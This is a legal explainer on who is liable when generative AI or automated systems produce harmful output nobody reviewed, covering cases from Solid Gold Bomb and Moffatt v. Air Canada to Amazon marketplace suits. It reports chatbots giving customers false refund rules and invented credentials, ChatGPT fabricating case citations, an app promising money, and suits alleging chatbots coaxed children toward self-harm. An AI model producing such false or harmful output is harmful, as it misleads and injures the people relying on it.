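# Who is liable when generative AI produces harmful output that nobody reviewed

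## What happens when software makes and sells something no person has checked?

Liability for AI output is about who must pay, or change what they do, when text, images, goods or actions that software produces cause harm. Much of the difficulty comes from unreviewed output, which reaches other people before anyone has checked it. Courts in the United States and Europe mostly apply older law on careless conduct, defective products, damaged reputations and broken contracts to such cases. The problem is older than chatbots, and a T-shirt company ran into it in 2013.

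Solid Gold Bomb printed shirts in Worcester, Massachusetts, while its founder, Michael Fowler, lived in Melbourne. *Man behind ‘Carry On’ T-shirts says company is ‘dead’* (Pagliery, 2013) reports that he began using a program to generate slogans in 2011, and that his catalogue grew from 1,000 designs to more than 10 million. In early 2012 he turned to "Keep Calm and Carry On", the British wartime poster, after hearing that a British company was trying to trademark the phrase.

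The script combined "Keep Calm and" with a verb from a list and one of 16 short endings, such as "On", "Off", "Him" or "Her". For each combination, it set the slogan in the style of the poster, placed it on an image of a shirt, generated a product description from the name and listed the shirt on Amazon. Fowler printed a shirt only after somebody ordered it, so an unsold design cost him almost nothing. Most of this comes from his apology, which Junkee's *These ‘Keep Calm And Hit Her’ T-Shirts Aren’t Going Over Well* reprinted. Pete Ashton, whose account appears in Boing Boing's *How an algorithm came up with Amazon's KEEP CALM*, guessed nearly the same steps and counted 529,493 Solid Gold Bomb clothing items on Amazon.

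The offensive slogans came from Fowler's verb list. He started with dictionaries and verb lists containing about 202,000 words, cut them to around 1,100, and used slightly more than 700. He made the last cut for length and similarity to the original poster, and told Pagliery that he had not gone over the list carefully. He had in mind slogans like "Keep Calm and Nurse On", which he got, but he also got "Keep Calm and Knife Her", "Keep Calm and Hit Her" and several slogans urging rape. Junkee reasonably asked how "rape" could have stayed on the list after he had removed so many other words.

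The designs were online for a year before shoppers noticed them in March 2013. Thousands of people complained to Amazon on Twitter. Amazon removed one range, then deleted all the designs after a second batch with "hit her" appeared soon afterwards, as The Journal's *Clothing company blames 'scripted computer process' for offensive shirts* recounts. On the day UPI (2013) reported Amazon UK's assurance that the shirts were no longer for sale, Sky News could still find one on the British and German sites. Fowler called the episode "a computer error of my creation" and accepted responsibility for it.

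That did not save the business. Amazon closed his accounts, then let him back three weeks later without the sales history that had raised his ranking in its search results. Orders fell from 400 a day to 100. CNNMoney's *Controversial T-shirt destroys business* (2013) reported that by June he had shut the company and let his last three employees go, and that he expected to owe $125,000 to his shipping partner and clothing supplier.

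No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The press reports mention no lawsuit, and the matter ended with delisting and lost orders. It is hard to see who would have sued. Fowler cancelled and refunded the 20 orders that had just come in, the offending shirts existed only as pictures, and a shopper disgusted by a slogan has usually suffered nothing that a court will compensate. A lawsuit would be easy to imagine if the script had drawn on a list of real people's names, because it could then have accused one of them of a crime.

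### Who could have checked

Solid Gold Bomb was the operator (some laws say "deployer"), the business that runs the generating software and puts its output before the public. It was also legally the manufacturer, since it made the finished shirt and sold it as its own. Whoever ran the printing machine would have seen the slogan, but only after someone ordered the shirt, when the listing had already been public for months.

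Amazon was the marketplace, an online service through which other sellers offer goods. The trade site ChannelX defended it in *Keep calm and don’t trust computers* (2013), arguing that it is "nigh on impossible" for a marketplace to vet every item and that the most anyone might expect is a keyword filter and quick removal after a complaint. Courts have since had to decide how far that argument excuses marketplaces in cases about goods more dangerous than T-shirts.

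Fowler wrote his own script, but a shop with the same idea today would more likely rent a model from its developer, the company that built or trained it. Sometimes the developer also runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the two companies are separate, with Microsoft running its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.

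*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) places most of the responsibility for ordinary generative AI on the user. On this view, someone who relies on a faulty contract drafted by ChatGPT is much like someone using a word processor, and courts will probably hold that person liable. *Acting with AI* (2026) makes a similar point about email, where the model writes a draft and the user decides whether to send it. This seems right for drafts. It looks weaker when people ask a question because they do not know the answer and could not spot a wrong one, and it does not help a third person whom the answer harms.

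An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be sued or pay anyone. This is also the starting point in English law, according to a draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, summarised in CMS's *UKJT consultation*. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose".

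Ordinary people do sometimes blame the AI itself. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in invented accidents involving generative AI, including a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not bear fault and asked the jurors to divide it again. In between 27% and 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift is counted, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user rather than to the company running the system. The jurors were online volunteers with no real plaintiff in front of them, but the results suggest that a company may benefit from blaming its AI even where doing so has no legal weight.

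### The routes a victim can take

A victim's harm has to fit a kind of claim that courts recognise. Many of these claims are torts, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines as acts or omissions that cause legally recognised harm to people or property. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them is direct enough, which usually means that the defendant could have anticipated that sort of harm. Fowler more or less conceded the breach when he apologised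 for his "carelessness", but a claim against him would have failed on the injury requirement. Courts are also warier of negligence claims where the only loss is money, which affects many claims over bad advice from software.

Under strict product liability, a commercial seller of a defective product is liable for the injury the defect causes, however careful the seller was. One reason courts give is that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the customer can. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law which Open Casebook quotes, lists three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a loose needle in the seam of one shirt. A design defect affects the whole product line, and the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk.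 A product can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product, and so whether these rules apply to it.

Defamation covers false statements that harm someone's reputation. The imaginary shirt with a real name on it would have led to a defamation claim. Judges developed the tort around speakers and writers who knew, or should have known, what they were saying, so it is awkward to apply to a statement that no person wrote.

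A customer may have a simpler claim in contract. If the seller made a promise about the goods or service and it was untrue, the customer can sue on that promise, which in sales of goods is called a warranty. Misrepresentation covers false statements that lead someone to make a deal or rely on what was said. Its careless form, negligent misstatement, is one of the claims the draft UK statement considers for falsehoods an AI system generates.

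Consumer protection law differs in that a government can bring the case. Statutes forbid unfair or deceptive business practices, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI largely on that basis. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes their main charge, which is that the company made unfounded claims of safety about a harmful product. No court has yet tested these allegations. This approach helps plaintiffs because the statements at issue are the company's own publicity, which people wrote and approved, so plaintiffs don't have to prove who should have read a particular chatbot answer.

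### What a ruling decides

Compensatory damages are money meant to put the victim back where they were before the harm, and in extreme cases a court adds punitive damages to punish. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the man's account to stay blocked, after his former girlfriend said he would use it to plan violence against her. That order protected her without deciding whether OpenAI owed her anything. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* (2026) reports that Texas is seeking both restrictions on ChatGPT and monetary penalties in its own suit against the company. Such penalties normally go to the state, not to victims.

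How far a case has got also matters. If a defendant files a motion to dismiss early on, the judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and asks only whether the plaintiff could win on those facts, as The Dispatch explained when covering *Garcia*, a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the Character.AI chatbot heavily. Judge Anne Conway let the core of that case go ahead in May 2025. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, which left the question open. The companies settled in January 2026, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), so the court never settled that question or decided whether they were liable.

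Most American rulings on harm from chatbots only let a case proceed. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, and that part of the argument was about whether state courts should go first. A headline that a judge has "ruled against" an AI company often means only that the case can continue.

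Summary judgment comes later and counts for more, because the judge looks at the evidence and decides the claim if no factual dispute needs a trial. OpenAI won the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI* this way in Georgia in May 2025, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel discusses it alongside *Garcia*. If a factual dispute does need a trial, the claim goes on to a trial and verdict. A Los Angeles jury returned a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google in March 2026, but Solicitors Journal's *Algorithmic liability and the new tobacco parallel* makes clear that the case concerned addictive features of Facebook and YouTube, not anything a model had written.

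### Reading the output and testing the system

Unlike anyone who runs a chatbot, Fowler could have read all the words his software combined. Some 700 verbs and 16 endings make about 11,200 slogans, which one person could read in two working days at five seconds each. At the same rate, the company's half-million Amazon listings would take about 92 working days. Reading only the verbs might take an hour and would have caught "rape". It could easily have missed "hit", which was an ordinary word for a company that mostly sold sports designs and was offensive only next to "her". Fowler acknowledged in his apology that some words became offensive in combination.

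A generative text model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the words so far. The software usually picks one of the likelier pieces with some randomness, adds it and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so a good answer in testing doesn't guarantee that a customer will get a good one. Writing about the UK taskforce's statement, the law firm A&O Shearman lists this unpredictability among the main difficulties, along with opaque reasoning and the user's limited control over the output.

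The volume of chatbot conversations makes the problem worse. By June 2026 almost half of American adults had used a generative chatbot, and no staff could read all those conversations before the answers went out. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* notes that some people object on privacy grounds even to software that monitors the conversations. Amazon could at least pull a listing after the first complaint, but a chatbot's answer has usually reached its only reader before anyone else could know it exists.

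Checking can mean reviewing an output or testing a system. In a review, a person looks at a particular answer before it goes out. In testing, people run the system on many sample requests before release, count the failures, change the system and run it again. An automatic filter of the kind ChannelX had in mind falls between the two. It screens every output, but no person reads what passes, and someone still has to test the filter.

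A reviewer can stop one bad shirt, but testing only estimates how often the software fails. Suppose a company tries 10,000 sample prompts and sees no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops to 5% only when $p$ reaches about 3 in 10,000. So at the usual 95% confidence level, the test can't rule out a rate nearly that high. At a million answers a day, that is up to 300 harmful answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the sample prompts resemble what people really type, which is probably a shaky assumption.

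The distinction affects what a plaintiff can try to prove. It is hard to argue that an employee should have read the fatal answer, because the software produces too many answers for people to read. The eight states suing OpenAI allege, among other things, that it rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. That allegation may fail, but it concerns a decision that identifiable people made before release, and they may have left records of it.

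## Can a business or a professional blame the software for an error?

Fowler said a computer error produced his T-shirts, but he accepted responsibility for them. Other businesses have argued in court that they were not responsible for a computer's error, and they have usually lost. An early American example involves a car insurer.

Alfred Bockhorst, a Kansas driver, let his State Farm policy lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October, he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told the company's local agent what had happened. The agent forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or that he had picked up the payment at about 1 p.m. The office's computer issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. that day, just before the accident. More than a month passed before State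 Farm told Bockhorst that the policy did not cover him.

Bockhorst argued that State Farm had waived its right to refuse him. A waiver requires someone to intentionally give up a known right, and State Farm replied that a computer following its routine had no intent. Judge Murrah of the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," and the court held the company to the notice (*State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst*, 1972).

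The facts made this case easier than it sounds from that line. By 6 October, four days before the notice went out, State Farm's adjuster and claims superintendent knew about the accident and the late payment. The court refused to let one department claim ignorance of what another knew. State Farm also conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if the agent had mentioned the accident. Because people had made so many mistakes, the court did not have to decide what happens when everyone does their job and the program still produces an unwanted result.

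### Trading programs and the programmer's knowledge

A Singapore case came closer to that situation. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader posting buy and sell offers on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The number of offers on the exchange gradually fell. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

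That price came from the trading firm B2C2, whose program was offering ether at 10 bitcoin each when the market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote most of the program, had chosen 10 as its fallback price. The program calculated its prices from other people's offers and would otherwise have stalled when there were too few.

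In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, under which a contract can fail if one side was mistaken about a basic term and the other side knew it. Two programs had made the deals, and nobody on either side knew about them at the time, so the Singapore Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew. The majority asked whether Boonen, when he wrote B2C2's program, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. Knowledge gained later also counts, up to the moment of the contract. Someone who discovers the other side's mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it would therefore fail the test, even if the original design was innocent.

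Boonen passed this test because the trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he learned of the trouble only the next morning, when he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority added that the two customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

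Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing these trades, which was obviously that something had broken. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because doing so would not have harmed anyone who had relied on them.

The majority's test relies on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. A court can sensibly ask why Boonen picked 10 bitcoin, but nobody picks the sentence that a language model will produce about refunds. That sentence depends on the developer's training of the model, the operator's instructions and the customer's wording of the question. If a court asked what the programmer knew about it, the answer would nearly always be "nothing", and companies would do better in court the less they understood their own systems.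 The trial judge anticipated this problem and expected the law to develop further, particularly for a computer that could "be said to have a mind of its own".

Some of the reasoning still applies. An operator who learns from complaints that its chatbot misstates a refund rule, and leaves it running, has the kind of later knowledge that the majority took into account. Mance's approach applies more easily, because it doesn't require anyone to have written the output. It would probably protect a dealer whose chatbot offered a new car for a dollar, since the buyer would know something had gone wrong, but it would do little to protect a company whose chatbot made a plausible mistake.

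### Chatbots that misinform customers

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot gave the plausible but wrong answer that someone who had already travelled could claim the reduction "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The answer included a link to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after the trip.

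Moffatt bought a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and later a return flight for C$845.38. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline argued that it had also given Moffatt a $200 coupon, which Moffatt denied accepting.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, held that Air Canada's chatbot was part of its website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. The famous claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions is how the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, interpreted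 that argument, and he called it "a remarkable submission". The airline's argument would have been weak even for a human employee, because agency law usually makes a company liable for what its staff tell customers.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements: a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. The duty came from the commercial relationship between the airline and its customer. On reliance, Rivers saw no reason a passenger should have to check one part of a website against another. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

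The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give $670.88, so Moffatt seems to have lost $20 to bad addition.)

*Moffatt* is a weak basis for a general rule. Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, and it did not supply the contract terms it relied on or explain how its chatbot worked. The conversation took place a few weeks before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may well have been following a script. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems right.

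The finding of carelessness also had little support, because Rivers cited no evidence of how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. He relied on the chatbot's wrong answer and on the airline's failure to explain why customers should have trusted the other page more. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that *Moffatt* and a later German case may point to a trend of courts in effect holding companies strictly liable for what chatbots on their own websites tell customers.

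The German case, heard by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, concerned Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known from reality television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the company's chatbot whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. It answered yes and offered to book an appointment. Its answers to further questions included two specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Neither doctor had completed specialist training, and the pages of the company's website had never claimed otherwise. According to Aesthetify, its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own material, such as website text. If so, accurate source material did not prevent the chatbot from hallucinating, which means producing a false statement as if it were fact.

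Aesthetify argued that its chatbot worked autonomously, that nobody could trace the cause of a particular answer, that the company had had no reason to expect this one, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes. In May 2026 the court in Hamm upheld every claim brought by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which published the judgment. The court regarded the chatbot as a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to customers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in 2021 of a program that assembled contracts, and the Hamm court did not think the opacity of the newer software made a legal difference.

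The best evidence of Aesthetify's control over the chatbot was its response to the association's complaint. It instructed the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist", and the false answers stopped. The court reasoned that a company able to do this had enough control over the chatbot all along. A tester could also easily have asked about the doctors' qualifications before launch.

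The court ordered Aesthetify to pay the association €260 for its warning letter and to stop making the false claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. No patient had to prove a loss. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026, because the court allowed an appeal.

By contrast, a Chinese court ruled for the provider of a general AI app in January 2026. A user had asked the app about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the app generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. City News Service reports that the court held that an AI lacks legal capacity and so cannot make a binding offer. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts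 also treat generative AI as a service and not a product, so a provider is liable only if it was at fault. Neither side appealed the ruling.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions both held that a chatbot is not a legal person. Rivers concluded that the chatbot's words must therefore be attributed to the airline, while the Hangzhou court concluded that its chatbot's promise could not be attributed to anyone. Much of the difference probably comes from the facts. Air Canada's chatbot gave believable information about the airline's own fares to someone about to buy a ticket. The Chinese app offered a stranger a large sum over a factual dispute, and few people would think the company meant it. DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026.

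### Lawyers who sign invented citations

None of these companies had anyone whose job was to approve each answer, but a lawyer who files a brief is responsible for approving what it says. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By signing, the lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the legal arguments have a proper basis. The rule is decades older than ChatGPT and makes no exception for research software.

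In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, ChatGPT fabricated case law for the lawyers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such material, lists ten fabricated items. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty for more than a failure to check, finding that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth and then misled the court.

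Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year. By October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to an analysis by Vaquill, a legal data company. Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves, and only 587 involve lawyers. Of those 587, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and an order to pay money in 158. The median amount was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204.38. Some of these sums are the other side's legal fees, not fines.

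Many cases end with a warning. At the other extreme, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer whose false citations led the judge to end the case as a sanction. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that Ohio's Supreme Court suspended a Cleveland lawyer indefinitely in November 2026. She had been dishonest about four invented cases, but she had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, so the penalty was only partly due to AI.

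Blaming the software rarely helps. One New York lawyer told the court that viruses and malware had affected his computer, and Charlotin records a $1,500 sanction. Blaming a reputable supplier doesn't work much better. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real documents still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Admitting the error does help. In February 2026, the federal appeals court in *Fletcher v. Experian* fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over one brief. The judge did not fine the one who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

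This duty is easy to impose because a particular person has signed the document, and anyone with a legal database can check whether a cited case exists in a minute or two. Reading the case to see whether it supports the argument might take another ten minutes, so checking even a brief with 40 citations takes about a day. Opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check, and a judge can penalize the use of an invented case without proof that it caused a loss.

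The filings have continued despite the clear duty. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by October. Lawyers were presumably using AI more and courts were looking harder, so we can't tell from these counts whether sanctions deter anyone.

A business such as an airline cannot have someone sign every chatbot answer, but it can list the facts about itself that customers are likely to ask about and test the chatbot on them. Air Canada's refund rule and the doctors' qualifications were as easy to check as a citation, and the companies already knew the right answers. The developer of a general chatbot cannot make such a list because people ask the chatbot about everything.

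### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California has now put into statute much of what the Canadian and German decisions held. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they "developed, modified, or used" may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The rule applies to the company that trained a model, a contractor that adapted it and the shop that put it on a website. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, the bill's author, linked it to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

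The law does not make anyone strictly liable, and the law firm Baker Botts calls its prohibition "narrow but targeted". The California Senate Judiciary Committee considered it alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A plaintiff who relies on that rule still has to prove the lack of care.

Defendants keep every other defence. They can present evidence that the AI did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. They can also argue comparative fault, meaning that someone else should bear part of the loss, whatever their contracts provide about sharing it. The statute refers to the fault of another "person or entity", so the AI presumably cannot be assigned a share. That could matter in jury trials, because over a third of the mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues blamed the AI.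 Some of them then moved that blame to the victim or the user, and AB 316 allows companies to encourage this.

If the earlier disputes had arisen in California under this law, Air Canada could not have argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but it could have argued that Moffatt should have followed the link. In a suit for damages, Aesthetify could not have used the chatbot's autonomy as a defense. It could still have blamed its contractor and argued that it had no reason to expect a false answer about the doctors' qualifications.

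That last argument is the hardest to separate from the one AB 316 bars, because "the AI did it on its own" and "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it" may rest on the same evidence. If courts ask whether a company could have predicted a particular sentence, companies will be able to reuse much of the barred defence as an argument about foreseeability. The defence should rarely succeed if courts instead ask whether the company could have predicted that a chatbot would sometimes invent facts, since by 2026 almost any business installing one knows that it might.

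## When does a marketplace answer for goods it listed without looking at them?

Air Canada and Aesthetify put chatbots on their own websites to talk about their own services. In the cases below, Amazon mostly listed goods that other businesses had chosen, priced and described. It had more than a million of these outside sellers by the time the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com Inc* (2019). A dangerous product could reach a buyer without anyone at Amazon looking at it, as Solid Gold Bomb's slogans did.

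In each of the leading cases, none of which involves AI, a judge had to decide whether a company was responsible for something harmful that passed through its largely automated system unseen.

Injured buyers usually rely on strict product liability, which covers commercial sellers, so the argument is mostly about whether Amazon was one. The answer depends on state law and differs from state to state.

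Who handled the goods may also matter. An outside seller can send its products to buyers itself, or it can pay for Fulfilment by Amazon. With that service, Amazon stores the goods in its warehouse, then packs and dispatches them when an order comes in.

### Who owned the goods

In April 2014 Trung Cao, who lived in Maryland, bought an LED headlamp on Amazon as a present for two friends. Two weeks later its batteries apparently malfunctioned and set fire to the friends' house, causing $313,166.57 in damage. Their insurer paid for it and sued Amazon to get the money back. Dream Light, which the product page named as the seller, had set the price and written the description. Amazon had stored the lamp, taken Cao's money, boxed the lamp and given it to UPS.

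In *Erie Insurance Company v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2019), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, gave "seller" its dictionary meaning: an owner who transfers title, or ownership, for a price. Dream Light had never transferred title to the lamp to Amazon, so Amazon was not the seller. Under their contract, title would pass to Amazon if Dream Light asked it to dispose of unsold stock, which implied that Amazon did not have title before then. The court thought Amazon's services "no more meaningful to the analysis" than those of UPS.

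Like UPS, Amazon did not own the goods, but the two had little else in common. Amazon ran the shop, collected the price and decided whether Dream Light could go on selling. The insurer compared Amazon with Home Depot, a chain of hardware shops, which seems closer to what Cao experienced. Judge Diana Gribbon Motz agreed with the result under existing law, but wrote that it would not "stand the test of time", according to Law360's *Online Retailers' Losing Streak Shows Evolving Liability*.

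Texas has kept the same test. Morgan McMillan's husband bought a remote control from "USA Shopping 7693", and Amazon stored and shipped it. Almost a year later, their 19-month-old daughter opened the battery compartment and swallowed the button battery. Surgeons removed it, but its fluid had permanently damaged her oesophagus. Amazon identified the seller as Hu Xi Jie, with an address in China. The seller never responded to the lawsuit.

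A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Texas whether Amazon was a seller under state law. In *Amazon.com, Incorporated v. Morgan McMillan* (2021), five justices answered no and two dissented. For ordinary sales, the majority limited liability to "those who relinquished title to the product at some point" on its way to the buyer. The dissenters relied on Amazon's control of the whole transaction, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Texas Supreme Court Says Amazon Isn’t the Seller of Marketplace Items*. The majority replied that if delivering a product were enough, every mail carrier might be a seller.

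Texas generally protects sellers who did not make the goods, but it makes an exception when the manufacturer is outside the court's reach. McMillan was in roughly that position. But the exception only helps someone who has a "seller" to sue, and the Texas Supreme Court held that Amazon wasn't one. Four days later, the Fifth Circuit's *McMillan v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2021) applied that holding and reversed the ruling that had let her claim continue.

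The Ohio case had the worst injury and the least involvement by Amazon. In early 2014 a friend of high school senior Logan Stiner searched Amazon for "pre-workout" and bought pure caffeine powder from an outside seller, Tenkoris, which shipped it to her. Three months after it arrived, she gave Logan some in a plastic bag, and he died that day. His father sued Amazon, Tenkoris, the friend, the Chinese manufacturer and the importer, and eventually Amazon was the only defendant left.

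Under Ohio's statute, a supplier is anyone who sells, packages or labels a product, among other things, or "otherwise participates" in putting it on the market. The Ohio Supreme Court read the last phrase in light of the words before it and concluded that a supplier must have some control over the product. Amazon had never touched the caffeine powder that killed a teenager, so the court found it not liable. Court News Ohio's *Amazon Not Liable for Teen's Death from Pure Caffeine Powder* reports that the justices were unanimous about the result and left it to the legislature to consider who could best bear the cost. Justice Michael Donnelly agreed only reluctantly, complaining that a family-run shop could be liable where Amazon was not.

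*What's on Their Minds* (2020) records that Justice Patrick Fischer asked Amazon's lawyer at the hearing about the argument that the company's algorithm had selected the product. The question is a good one for AI cases, because the friend had typed in a general term and Amazon's software decided which products she saw. But a test that depends on control of the powder itself gives little weight to software that only controls who sees it.

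### Who could have pressed for safety

Six weeks after the headlamp decision, a Third Circuit panel reached the opposite result under Pennsylvania law, by two votes to one. Heather Oberdorf was walking her dog in January 2015 when it lunged and a metal ring on its collar broke. The retractable leash sprang back into her glasses and permanently blinded her left eye. A seller calling itself The Furry Gang had sent her the collar from Nevada. Neither she nor Amazon could find anyone from the business afterwards.

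Pennsylvania's courts had a four-part test for deciding who counts as a seller. It considered whether the defendant was the only business the victim could realistically sue, whether liability would encourage safety, whether the defendant could keep defective goods out of circulation better than the buyer could, and whether it could spread the cost of injuries through its prices. The courts had applied the test to an auctioneer that auctioned a tractor for an identifiable owner, and found that it was not a seller. The Third Circuit panel thought Amazon was one. An Amazon vice president had admitted that the company generally took no precautions to ensure that its vendors were in good legal standing, and its contract required them to communicate with customers only through Amazon. The panel thought Amazon had in this way helped the vendor, The Furry Gang, to hide.

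The dissenting judge objected that a company should not become liable simply because it can pay. The judge also argued that the ruling would force Amazon into a fundamentally new business model, since it did not generally check its listings for dangerous products. The majority replied that Amazon could already remove any listing it liked. This answers only part of the objection, because Amazon would have needed to know that the collar's ring was weak, and finding that out in advance would have required someone to test it.

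The full court agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's opinion in Oberdorf's favor (Steptoe's *Recent Losing Streak for Online Marketplaces Signals Developing Liability Trend*). In June 2020 it asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court whether a business like Amazon is strictly liable for goods it neither possessed nor owned (Marshall Dennehey's *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com, Inc*). That question went unanswered because the two sides told the court in September that they had resolved the dispute and would dismiss the case (Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Appears to Settle 3d Cir. Case Over Dog Collar Injury* (2020)). The vacated opinion has no force as precedent, though people still cite *Oberdorf* as the case that made Amazon liable.

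California's rulings still stand. In August 2016, Angela Bolger paid $12.30 for a replacement laptop battery from "E-Life", a name used by a Hong Kong company called Lenoge. Amazon stored the battery in its Oakland warehouse, shipped it to her in Amazon-branded packaging, and kept $4.87 of the price. Bolger believed Amazon was the seller. The battery exploded a few months later, and she spent two weeks in hospital with serious burns.

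In *Bolger v. Amazon.com, LLC* (2020), the California Court of Appeal looked at the reasons for strict liability rather than whether Amazon fit the word "seller". California had extended strict liability to retailers in 1964 because a shop may be the only business a victim can reach, may be able to press manufacturers for safer goods, and can share the cost of injuries with its suppliers. The court found that all three reasons applied to Amazon. Lenoge, which had listed the product, had not appeared in court, and serving papers on another company, in China, might have taken two or three years. Amazon could demand safety documents and drop sellers that didn't supply them. Its contract already required sellers to reimburse it for claims over their products.

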